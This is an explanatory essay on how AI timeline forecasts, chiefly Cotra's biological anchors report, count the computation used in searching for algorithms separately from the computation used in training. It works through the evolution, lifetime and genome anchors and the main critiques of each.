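# Counting the search for algorithms and the training of models separately in AI timeline forecasts

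## Two loops of learning and the computation each uses

Some forecasts of advanced AI treat computation as the main obstacle. The forecaster estimates how many operations a computer must perform to produce the system, then estimates when a developer could afford that many. Many of these estimates start from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends decades learning. All animal brains over the course of evolution performed an estimated 10^41 operations, while one human brain performs about 10^24 on the way to adulthood. To predict a date from these totals, the forecaster has to decide which of them an AI developer will need to match, or how much of each.

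Both counts are in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. The estimates are so large and uncertain that forecasters mostly compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten. The total for evolution is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the total for one lifetime.

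Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large formulas whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest kind of network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with a billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP to process an input. Developers set the parameters by training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for general readers, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. The network starts in a random state and receives a million labelled photos, and after each photo its parameters change slightly to bring it closer to the right answer. The whole process, from random state to finished model, is called a training run. A run takes more computation if the model is bigger or if each try at the task takes longer.

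Learning in mice happens in two loops. A mouse's genome sets how its brain grows, what it finds rewarding and how readily its neural connections change. Over its life the mouse learns where the food is and which noises mean danger, but almost none of this enters its genome. If the mouse breeds, it passes on its genes with a few random changes. Mice whose genes make them better learners tend to leave more young, so the genomes improve over many generations.

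Researchers at an AI company edit code that sets the network's structure and training procedure, including the hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the model or the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters). The researchers then train a model, look at the result, usually discard the trained parameters, and change the code for the next attempt.

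The inner loop is the learning one design does in a single run, which is a lifetime for a mouse and a training run for a model. The outer loop is the search over designs, whether by mutation and selection, an automated program, or people with ideas about what to try next.

### The price of a search

The computation that an outer loop uses follows from a simple identity:

search cost = number of candidates tried × computation per trial

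Selection itself takes almost no computation. When one mouse leaves six young and another leaves none, selection has already happened, and no further computation is necessary. A researcher comparing two trained models only has to subtract one test score from the other, and the tests take far less computation than the training did. Producing a new candidate, through a mutation or an edited line of code, also takes very little computation. Nearly all of the outer loop's computation therefore comes from the inner runs. Researchers' own thinking requires salaries and calendar time, but forecasts of this kind leave it out of the FLOP total.

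Evolution can test a genome only by growing an animal. Researchers often have a cheaper option, which is to try an idea on a small model or a short run before committing to the big one. Let C stand for the computation in the full run, N for the number of trials and f for the average size of a trial as a fraction of the full run. Then:

total = N × f × C + C

The final C is the full run, which the developer still has to carry out after settling on a design.

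Suppose the full run takes 1,000 units of computation. Fifty trials at 2% of full size take 50 × 20 = 1,000 units, so the search doubles the total to 2,000, an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If each of the fifty trials has to be a full run, the search takes 50,000 units and the total rises to 51,000, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Ten thousand trials at 0.1% of full size take 10,000 units, for a total of 11,000. The increase depends on N × f, the number of trials times the fraction of a full run each one uses, which gives the size of the search in full runs. Evolution was an extremely large search by this measure, because 10^41 FLOP is equivalent to 10^17 human lifetimes of brain activity.

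A small value of f helps only if small trials identify the same best designs as full-sized trials would. Some design changes help only in large models or after long training, and a developer who tests those at 1% of full size will discard good ideas and keep bad ones. The smallest trial size that is still informative has to be found by experiment, and it varies with the ability the developer is seeking.

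### The six hypotheses in Cotra's forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) brought these counts into wide use. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might become affordable. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra gave a working measure of that effect, which is that economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The forecast uses a single trained model as a stand-in for this change, a model general enough that many copies of it at work would bring the change about.

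Earlier writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. Cotra told Filan that this approach underestimates the difficulty, because someone with such a computer still has to find the program to run on it. Cotra's report added a thorough estimate of the computation needed to find that program.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to the report, divides the method into two questions. One is how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. The other is when somebody could afford that much, given that algorithms improve, computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. Spending on the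 largest run would rise quickly until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy. The median came out at 2052. (A later look back on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found the price and spending forecasts close but put algorithmic progress at 200% a year, against a forecast of 30%.)

Most of the report deals with the training requirement. Cotra set out six hypotheses about it and gave each a probability distribution and a weight.

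| Hypothesis | What the estimate rests on | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One human brain growing to adulthood, corrected for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model of roughly brain size; one useful signal per second to 17 minutes of experience | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Brain-like running costs, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
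| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with one signal per 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with one signal per 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than under the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

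The three neural-network hypotheses together carry 65% of the weight. All three start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and multiply it by ten, on the assumption that human designs are somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. They differ in horizon length, which is how much experience a learner needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it did. Experience is measured in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. A program that predicts the next word gets a signal at every word. A program that plays StarCraft may have to finish the game first, and an animal under natural selection may need years before it has reproduced or failed to. Training compute is the product of the model's FLOP per subjective second, the horizon length and the number of signals it needs, so a horizon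 a thousand times longer requires about a thousand times more compute. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in these hypotheses.

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the hypothesis describes the smallest amount of computation that would be enough for transformative AI. Cotra thus gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon estimate or less would be enough, and a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's estimate or less would be. If even evolution's total is not enough, Cotra assumes there will be no transformative AI this century.

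The lifetime anchor's low weight comes partly from an argument about markets. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019 and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if slightly more compute could produce a transformative model, some company would have trained one already. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and discounted values from there up to 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It barely changed the hypotheses with high estimates.

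Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Equal weights gave a similar median date but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years. David Roodman objected to the way Cotra mixed the frameworks in an April 2020 review of a draft, which the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes at length. He argued that the frameworks contradict one another although they are all supposed to measure the same thing. Someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity should multiply the distributions together, which favours values that all of them allow, whereas Cotra took a weighted average. Commenters under the post replied that the anchors are rival accounts of what the first transformative model will look like, so at most one can be right, and averaging is the proper way to express doubt about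 which. That reply seems correct about the arithmetic.

This does not rule out Roodman's alternative, which was to model two levels of training at once. On the lower level, a single network trains or an organism matures. On the upper level, researchers explore designs or a species evolves, and each complete lower-level run contributes to one step of this search. A forecaster who builds the model this way has to state how many runs the search will take, while one who lists competing estimates of total computation can leave that number unstated.

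### Where the cost of research appears

Each median in the table covers a single training run. Cotra defines the requirement as the computation that would suffice if researchers using the methods of 2020 had roughly two to five years to try. A later Open Philanthropy report, on how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, specifies that experts would have those years to experiment with the new quantity of computation and design a training run. In the notation above, the table gives only the final C and excludes the N × f × C used in the earlier experiments.

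The anchors differ in how much of the search for algorithms they include in the FLOP count. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers would have to "write down the baby's development algorithm", as Cotra put it to Filan, and the training run would then repeat only the learning a growing child does. The count excludes evolution's search for that algorithm because a few years of human research replace it. The evolution anchor assumes that a developer has to redo the search as well as the child's learning, so it counts both. The search makes up practically all of the total, at 10^41 FLOP compared with 10^24 for the child's learning. Cotra described the genome anchor to Filan as "conceptually halfway" between the two, with a search that still has to happen but goes much faster than evolution's did.

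The long-horizon hypothesis also puts some of the outer loop inside the run. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm by hand that learns from as little experience as a person does. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. The report's answer is meta-learning, in which an ordinary hand-written procedure trains a model until the model itself becomes a good learner. Cotra worked through the cost of a model that could pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do:

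- One trial lasts a subjective hour. At 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, that is 3,600 × 10^11 = 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.
- The number of trials follows a scaling rule, 1,700 × (number of parameters)^0.8. For 3 billion parameters it gives about 6.5 × 10^10 trials. (The formula in the report has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but 3 billion is the value that yields the stated total.)
- The product is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the report's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

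The search-cost identity applies here too. Learning a game within an hour is the inner loop, and adjusting the model's parameters over billions of such hours is the outer loop. A developer would still record both loops as a single training run.

The forecast accounts for research outside the training run in two other ways. It includes some of that research as time, in the two to five years. It counts work that improves methods after 2020 as algorithmic progress, which lowers the required computation year by year. The Open Philanthropy report on automation measures the same gain as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software quality, so one FLOP in 2025 might do the work of ten in 2020. Neither the time nor the algorithmic progress includes the computation that the research itself uses, although the same report allows that a shortage of computation for experiments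 might slow software progress. Karnofsky also points out that developers have to hire researchers and run experiments, as well as buy computing power, to train a model.

The 2020 forecast's budget includes some money for experiments. To set the upper limit on spending, the half of the forecast that deals with affordability assumes that a whole project costs about five times as much as its final training run. Even if the other four-fifths all went to experiments and none to salaries or data, the search for algorithms could use no more computation than four final runs.

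## What the evolution and lifetime totals include and leave out

The evolution total is the product of three rough numbers: the time since the first neurons, the number of animals alive at a typical moment, and the computation each animal's nervous system performs per second. Cotra spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any other and expected that further research could easily improve these numbers.

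Virtually all animals have neurons, so the count begins where animals branched off from other life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which the 2020 report rounds to 10^16. For the population it uses nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and the estimate takes the middle value. *C. elegans*, the nematode that biologists know best, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). The estimate allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, or about one operation per synapse per second. Then:

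10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode and left out humans. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of the period, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now.

The evolution total of 10^41 FLOP covers every second of every animal's life, so it already includes the inner loops, which are the learning each animal does during its life. Selection adds almost nothing, for the reasons given earlier. A forecaster who starts from this total should not add compute for each candidate's lifetime learning again.

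The figure of 10^17 human lifetimes only converts the total into different units. Roughly 10^11 people have ever been born, and even if all of them had lived to 32, their brains would account for 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total. A worm that lives for 10^6 seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^10 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP is equivalent to 10^31 worm lives. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed. In terms of the search-cost identity, evolution ran an enormous number of trials, and nearly all of them used very little computation. Most were on nervous systems that use 10^14 times less computation in a lifetime than a person's does.

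Shulman and Bostrom started their own count with 10^19 insects, assumed each has the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. More detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together take up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. They give the result as the speed a computer would need to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, which is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. (The inputs as printed multiply to 10^34 at the low end.) A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The 10^41 figure is near the bottom of this range, and most of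 the spread comes from uncertainty about how much a neuron's chemistry and shape affect what it computes.

### Savings over natural selection

Evolution's total includes waste, much of which a developer repeating the search could avoid. For example, food and space determine how many worms live in a niche, and Cotra thought the resulting populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Fitness was also a noisy signal, since an owl can eat the best learner in a litter before it breeds, but an engineer could build a test that measures only the behaviour in question.

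Machine learning results by 2020 also suggested that developers were more efficient than natural selection. AlphaStar's entire training took 10^23 FLOP, which the world's animals perform in a hundredth of a second at the rate above. If developers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have had about the abilities of the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

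Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much of the selection on Earth was for other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle on a figure for how much avoiding these inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed, but suggest that it could be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

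A saving of 5 orders of magnitude reduces 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, which is still far out of reach. With 10 orders the total is 10^31, the same as the median for Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. With 25 it is 10^16, equal to ten seconds of activity in one human brain, which is too little to be believable for a search for general intelligence. A saving that large makes sense only when applied to the most detailed and compute-intensive simulations in the paper's range.

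Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, accounted for the inefficiency of evolution by giving the evolution anchor less weight. The best-guess version of Hobbhahn's adapted model gives it 3%, against 10% in the original, and a separate personal estimate gives it 5%. Part of the reason is that gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, calculates from each batch of examples which way every parameter should move. Mutation changes a genome at random, and the animal's success or failure provides only one crude signal about all the changes together. Hobbhahn also argues that developers can skip long stretches of evolution by building human knowledge into a system. The lower weight reflects a belief that some method that needs less computation will work first, and it doesn't change the 10^41 estimate itself.

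Cotra agreed that there were fairly straightforward ways to beat evolution but kept the median at 10^41, partly as a rough allowance for computation the count leaves out. For the earliest ancestors, for instance, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the few neurons. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have implied, oddly, that evolution needs less computation than gradient descent, which is more efficient. The long-horizon hypothesis, which relies on gradient descent, has a median of 10^38. The distribution around 10^41 already includes much of the possible saving, because it is very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side.

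### The cost of an environment and a search space

The evolution total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment that animals' neurons respond to, which a computer replaying evolution would also have to do. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in 2022 that this omission could make the total too low by many orders of magnitude. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected attempts to estimate the missing computation, including one by the forecaster Ege Erdil and one by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, and added their own estimate.

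| Estimate | How it is calculated | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's examples | A computer that runs the game Minecraft (5 × 10^11 FLOP/s) or a model of the atmosphere (4 × 10^13 FLOP/s), for a billion years | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29, added to 10^41 |
| Erdil | The energy that Earth receives from the Sun, divided by the physical minimum for erasing one bit, with large reductions for inefficiency and unused energy | 10^45 |
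| Meandering Moose | 10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and surroundings × 10^16 seconds, at 1 FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Erdil's method, with the energy efficiency of a real brain or body | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |

Sempere's examples, such as Minecraft on a home computer, are each a single machine running a single world. They look negligible beside 10^41, but the evolution simulation would need surroundings for 10^21 worms. The neurons in the evolution total use 10^25 FLOP/s, so an environment that used the same amount would double the total. That amount is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, or one Minecraft-capable computer for every 25 square metres. It is also 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed its own surroundings at Minecraft's level of detail, the environment would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s and the total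 would rise to about 5 × 10^48. The correction is therefore either trivial or more than seven orders of magnitude, depending on whether the amount of detail has to grow with the area or with the number of animals.

Nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question and made little progress. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment would closely resemble nature, and thought one designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient. They also considered giving the simulated creatures robot bodies in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But real bodies move in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years to repeat.

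The atom-by-atom figure is hard to defend as a requirement. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per second is almost certainly too little to simulate an atom, that the factor of a million is unexplained, and that many atoms in a human body have nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence. The energy method has firmer inputs, but it also depends on a biological guess. A brain that uses about 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, all the energy that Earth receives in a billion years would give roughly 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Any answer near 10^40 therefore assumes that only a tiny share of sunlight powers nervous systems, and that share must be guessed in much the same way as the worm count. The method also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process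 itself.

Jennifer Lin's objection concerns the range of designs the search would cover. To rerun evolution, a programmer first has to specify that range. Evolution could reach brains with elaborate feedback circuits, complicated rules for how activity changes from moment to moment, and wiring that changes over a lifetime. Ahuja and Schmidt report Lin's view that this range is much larger than the range of 2020 algorithms, in ways that nobody knows how to write down. Lin proposed defining a set of designs broad enough to include animal brains and then working out how much computation various search methods would need to search it, with brute-force search as the upper limit, but no one has done this calculation.

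A reader of Lin's *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022) argued that if the brain depends on some special architecture, a programmer imitating evolution might define the set of candidate designs so narrowly that it excludes that architecture, or so broadly that even 10^44 FLOP would not find it. The reader put Lin's probability for this possibility at about 50%, Cotra's at 10% and their own at 5% at most. Lin accepted this description and replied that such a free parameter may dominate the whole discussion of dates. This is a more serious problem for the evolution anchor than a few extra orders of magnitude. Forecasters often treat 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling because it was enough for evolution to search the designs that biology could build, but it may not be enough to search a different set.

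### How lucky the Earth was

Even an exact rerun of evolution might not produce human-level intelligence, because the first run may have been a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. In both, everyone who asks how likely such intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn little from our own existence about how hard it was to evolve.

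Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so this rule almost rules out the 1-in-10^1000 universe. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from all actual observers. Every observer has a successful evolutionary history, so success on Earth does not distinguish the two universes, and other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

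Some of that evidence comes from animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants. Any observers would have to find these abilities in their own ancestry, but the abilities did not have to evolve in other lineages too. Memory and tool use were therefore probably not very hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. This evidence does not cover the first neurons, which evolved only once, or human-level ability, for which there is no second example.

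The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests a limit on how many "hard steps" intelligence needed, where a hard step is one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the habitable time left at the end is about as long as the gaps between them. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left. If there were seven hard steps, only 21% of the successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, so many more than seven is unlikely. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

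Multiplying 10^41 FLOP by the number of planets per success can overstate the compute needed to allow for bad luck, because one long run can replace many parallel ones. The chance of completing *n* hard steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps, a run ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. In the median scenario of a model by the economist Robin Hanson, there are about six hard steps, and one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Simulating 10^20 copies of the Earth would add 20 orders of magnitude to the compute required. A single run 2,000 times as long would raise the chance of success by about the same factor but add only 3.3 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil combined Hanson's model with this advantage of long runs and put the correction at no more than 6 orders of magnitude,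 for a total of up to 10^47 FLOP.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. If everything that matters for general intelligence appeared in the last 10 million years, and hard steps come about 300 million years apart, that period probably contains no hard steps. This helps a developer only if the developer can get the abilities of earlier animals without searching for them.

### One human lifetime

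The lifetime total needs only two numbers. An estimate by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy puts the brain's computation at around 10^15 FLOP/s, and Cotra allowed 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Beginning at conception would make no noticeable difference. The total covers all the brain's activity, including whatever it does to keep the body running.

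Cotra did not expect developers to have a learning algorithm as good as a baby's, and placed the median three orders of magnitude higher, at 10^27 FLOP, before the market adjustment described earlier. Most of the reasons concern inefficiency. Existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and OpenAI's Dota program played for 200 lifetimes. A model made ten times larger by inefficient design uses ten times the computation per second and also needs more seconds of training. Cotra regarded a lifetime of learning as something like the manufacture of an adult mind, and Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, had found that human artefacts typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

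The remaining reason for the shift of three orders of magnitude concerns the outer loop. Babies may be born with a rough idea of what faces look like, how language is structured and where one object ends and another begins. Evolution developed these innate priors over many generations, and the lifetime total includes none of that computation. A developer would have to find out by trial and error how to build them in, or let the model acquire them through extra training. The shift therefore includes a small amount of computation for repeating evolution's work. If the whole shift went to search, it would be enough for 1,000 full-sized trials. Cotra in effect called the choice of three "somewhat arbitrary", and gave the distribution a long tail of higher values in case 1,000 times the lifetime total is still too little.

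The market argument then counted against the whole hypothesis as well as its lowest values. If 10^27 FLOP were enough, investors in 2020 were badly undervaluing AI companies, and the yearly economic value of machine learning would have had to jump straight from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. Cotra did not think markets were perfectly efficient but found this hard to believe.

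The hypothesis also fitted poorly with what was known about training. It could hold if a model much smaller than the brain, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, were enough and could learn from feedback every few seconds. It could also hold if researchers found a way, within two to five years, for a brain-sized model to learn from as little experience as a child does. Cotra considered both unlikely and gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%.

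### Two defences of the lifetime total

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, defends the low total under assumptions that Cotra had explicitly set aside and that Byrnes does not fully accept either. These are that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that researchers will eventually work it out, though nobody has yet.

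Most of the objections are then much weaker. Evidence about how much data neural networks need does not apply to a different kind of learner, and one that works like the brain should need about as much experience as the brain. The market argument fails because, as Byrnes rightly argues, a company cannot pay for a training run for an algorithm that does not exist. The absence of a transformative model in 2020 is evidence against cheap training with the methods of 2020, but only very weak evidence about methods that nobody had.

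Byrnes also rejects the comparison with manufactured goods as double counting. Carlsmith's estimate already expresses the brain's work in computer operations, and at roughly 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer would need 200 kilowatts to perform 10^15 of them a second. A brain needs 20 watts, so the conversion already allows for the computer using 10,000 times as much power. Multiplying by another 1,000 would raise the computer's power to 200 megawatts without justification.

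Byrnes expects the correction to go below 1 after a few years of optimisation. A laptop can multiply two numbers by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator, but it works far faster if it multiplies them directly. Similarly, if thirty neurons wired in a loop only produce a regular rhythm, a programmer could replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for the computer, without simulating neurons.

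On this account, a full training run might cost less than $10 million. Byrnes thinks one or two full runs could be enough, along with many small studies to choose the settings (elsewhere he allows for 10 to 100 runs). He considers it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that the industry would be training transformative models less than ten years after someone understands the algorithm.

The argument arrives at a low compute estimate by assuming that the outer loop, the search for the algorithm, has already succeeded. The essay doesn't estimate how long that search will take or how many failed candidates researchers would have to train. A forecaster who accepts the whole argument therefore knows roughly how much computation the training run will need, but not when it will happen.

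In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, based a complete forecast on learning within a single lifetime. In Cannell's model, the capability of the best systems rises with their total training computation, which is computation per step multiplied by the number of steps. Cannell ranked animal brains and neural networks by this measure, with a roundworm at 10^11 operations, a honey bee at 10^17, a raven at 2 × 10^22 and GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23. The human brain is at 10^25, ten times higher than in the derivation above, because Cannell assumes it performs more operations per second. The ranking agrees fairly well with intuitive judgements of intelligence. Cannell extended the trend in training runs and gave a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032.

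Cannell deliberately leaves out evolution's computation. The parts of the human brain are also present in other mammals, and our ancestors separated from other apes too recently for a major new structure to have evolved. Cannell concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and that the design was probably not very hard to find.

We cannot test that conclusion with a ranking of this kind, because it contains only successes. Every animal on the list has a nervous system that survived selection, and every network is one that its developers thought worth publishing. The list omits designs that used just as much computation but learned little, and an outer loop uses its computation on those designs. Cannell also says that ideas for better algorithms are easy to come up with but take a great deal of computation to test. The model has no term for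 that computation, which is part of the search.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

In 2020, training the most advanced AI model still took less computation than the lifetime total. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, or a tenth of what a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. The largest training runs of 2025 far exceeded the lifetime total. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

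The world economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years, so 10^24 FLOP was evidently not enough with the designs that developers had. This fits Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. Better methods make the 2025 run equivalent to a larger run with 2020 methods, but how much larger depends on the rate of progress. If requirements halve every two and a half years, as in the original forecast, five years of progress multiply 5 × 10^26 by four and give 2 × 10^27, still below the median. At the later estimate of 200% a year, the multiplier is 3^5 = 243 and the result is about 10^29, ten times the median. The faster rate would mean that training has already passed the lower half of the lifetime distribution without transforming the economy. This is weaker evidence against those lower values than it looks, because a model's effects take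 time to appear. Hobbhahn allows up to four years between when someone could train a transformative model and when it has had transformative effects.

The same run is tiny beside the evolution total. At 10^25 FLOP/s, animal brains together perform the run's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 50 seconds, and they would match a run ten times larger in less than ten minutes. Developers have used this much compute to train models that write working software and hold conversations in dozens of languages, so those abilities clearly did not require anything close to the evolution total.

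The estimate for Grok 4 covers the training of one model, so it should be compared to one lifetime. It leaves out the computation used in the outer loop of experiments that led to the design. If a model trained with 500 lifetimes of computation still learns some things less well than a person, we cannot tell from that total whether its design is worse than the one evolution found or its training was too short. Models also learn largely from text that people wrote, which gives them the results of many millions of human lifetimes of learning. Neither the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP nor the Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP includes the computation those people's brains did.

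## The genome as a parameter count, an estimate between the two

Cotra's genome anchor is an estimate for a developer who still has to search for a learning algorithm but can do it more efficiently than evolution did. It falls between the lifetime total, which leaves out that search, and the evolution total, which includes an extremely wasteful one.

The estimate starts from how little information a genome holds. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes, or 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. An adult brain has at least 10^14 synapses, more than 130,000 for every byte, so the genome can't specify each connection separately. It contains instructions for growing a brain and for changing the connections as the brain learns.

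Natural selection worked on these instructions. A mutation that makes connections slightly easier to change affects billions of them at once, and selection keeps or discards that one mutation. A search over brains would have had to set every connection separately. Cotra's intuition was that evolution searched the space of small genomes that code for large brains, which is far smaller than the space of all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same. Their model would use about as much computation per second as a brain but have only as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes. That is a small number even by 2020 standards. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, twice the genome's count.

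### The training formula

Cotra used one formula for the genome anchor and the three neural-network hypotheses:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. In an example that Epoch AI quotes from Cotra's report, a language model performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, while a person reads three or four. The model therefore uses about as much computation per subjective second as a person does.

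H is the horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. If a model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence.

P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, each of them one horizon long. K and α are the constants of a scaling law that Cotra derived from theory and from the training of existing models. K sets the overall level of the data requirement, and α determines how quickly it grows with the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters doubles the data needed if α is 1, but raises it by only 74% if α is 0.8.

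For the genome anchor, F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the brain, and P is 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra let H range from 1 to 32 subjective years, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely. The midpoint is about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, a little over five years. One data point then takes

F × H = 10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The simplest assumption about data is one data point per parameter (K = 1 and α = 1), which gives

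1.7 × 10^24 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

The scaling law with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values in Cotra's video-game example, requires 1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^10 data points, or about 28 per parameter. The total becomes

1.7 × 10^24 × 2.1 × 10^10 ≈ 4 × 10^34 FLOP

Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP is between these two results and corresponds to a little over two data points per parameter. It comes from combining whole probability distributions for the terms of the formula, so no single set of values has to reproduce it exactly. (Epoch AI's guide puts the median at about 10^33.)

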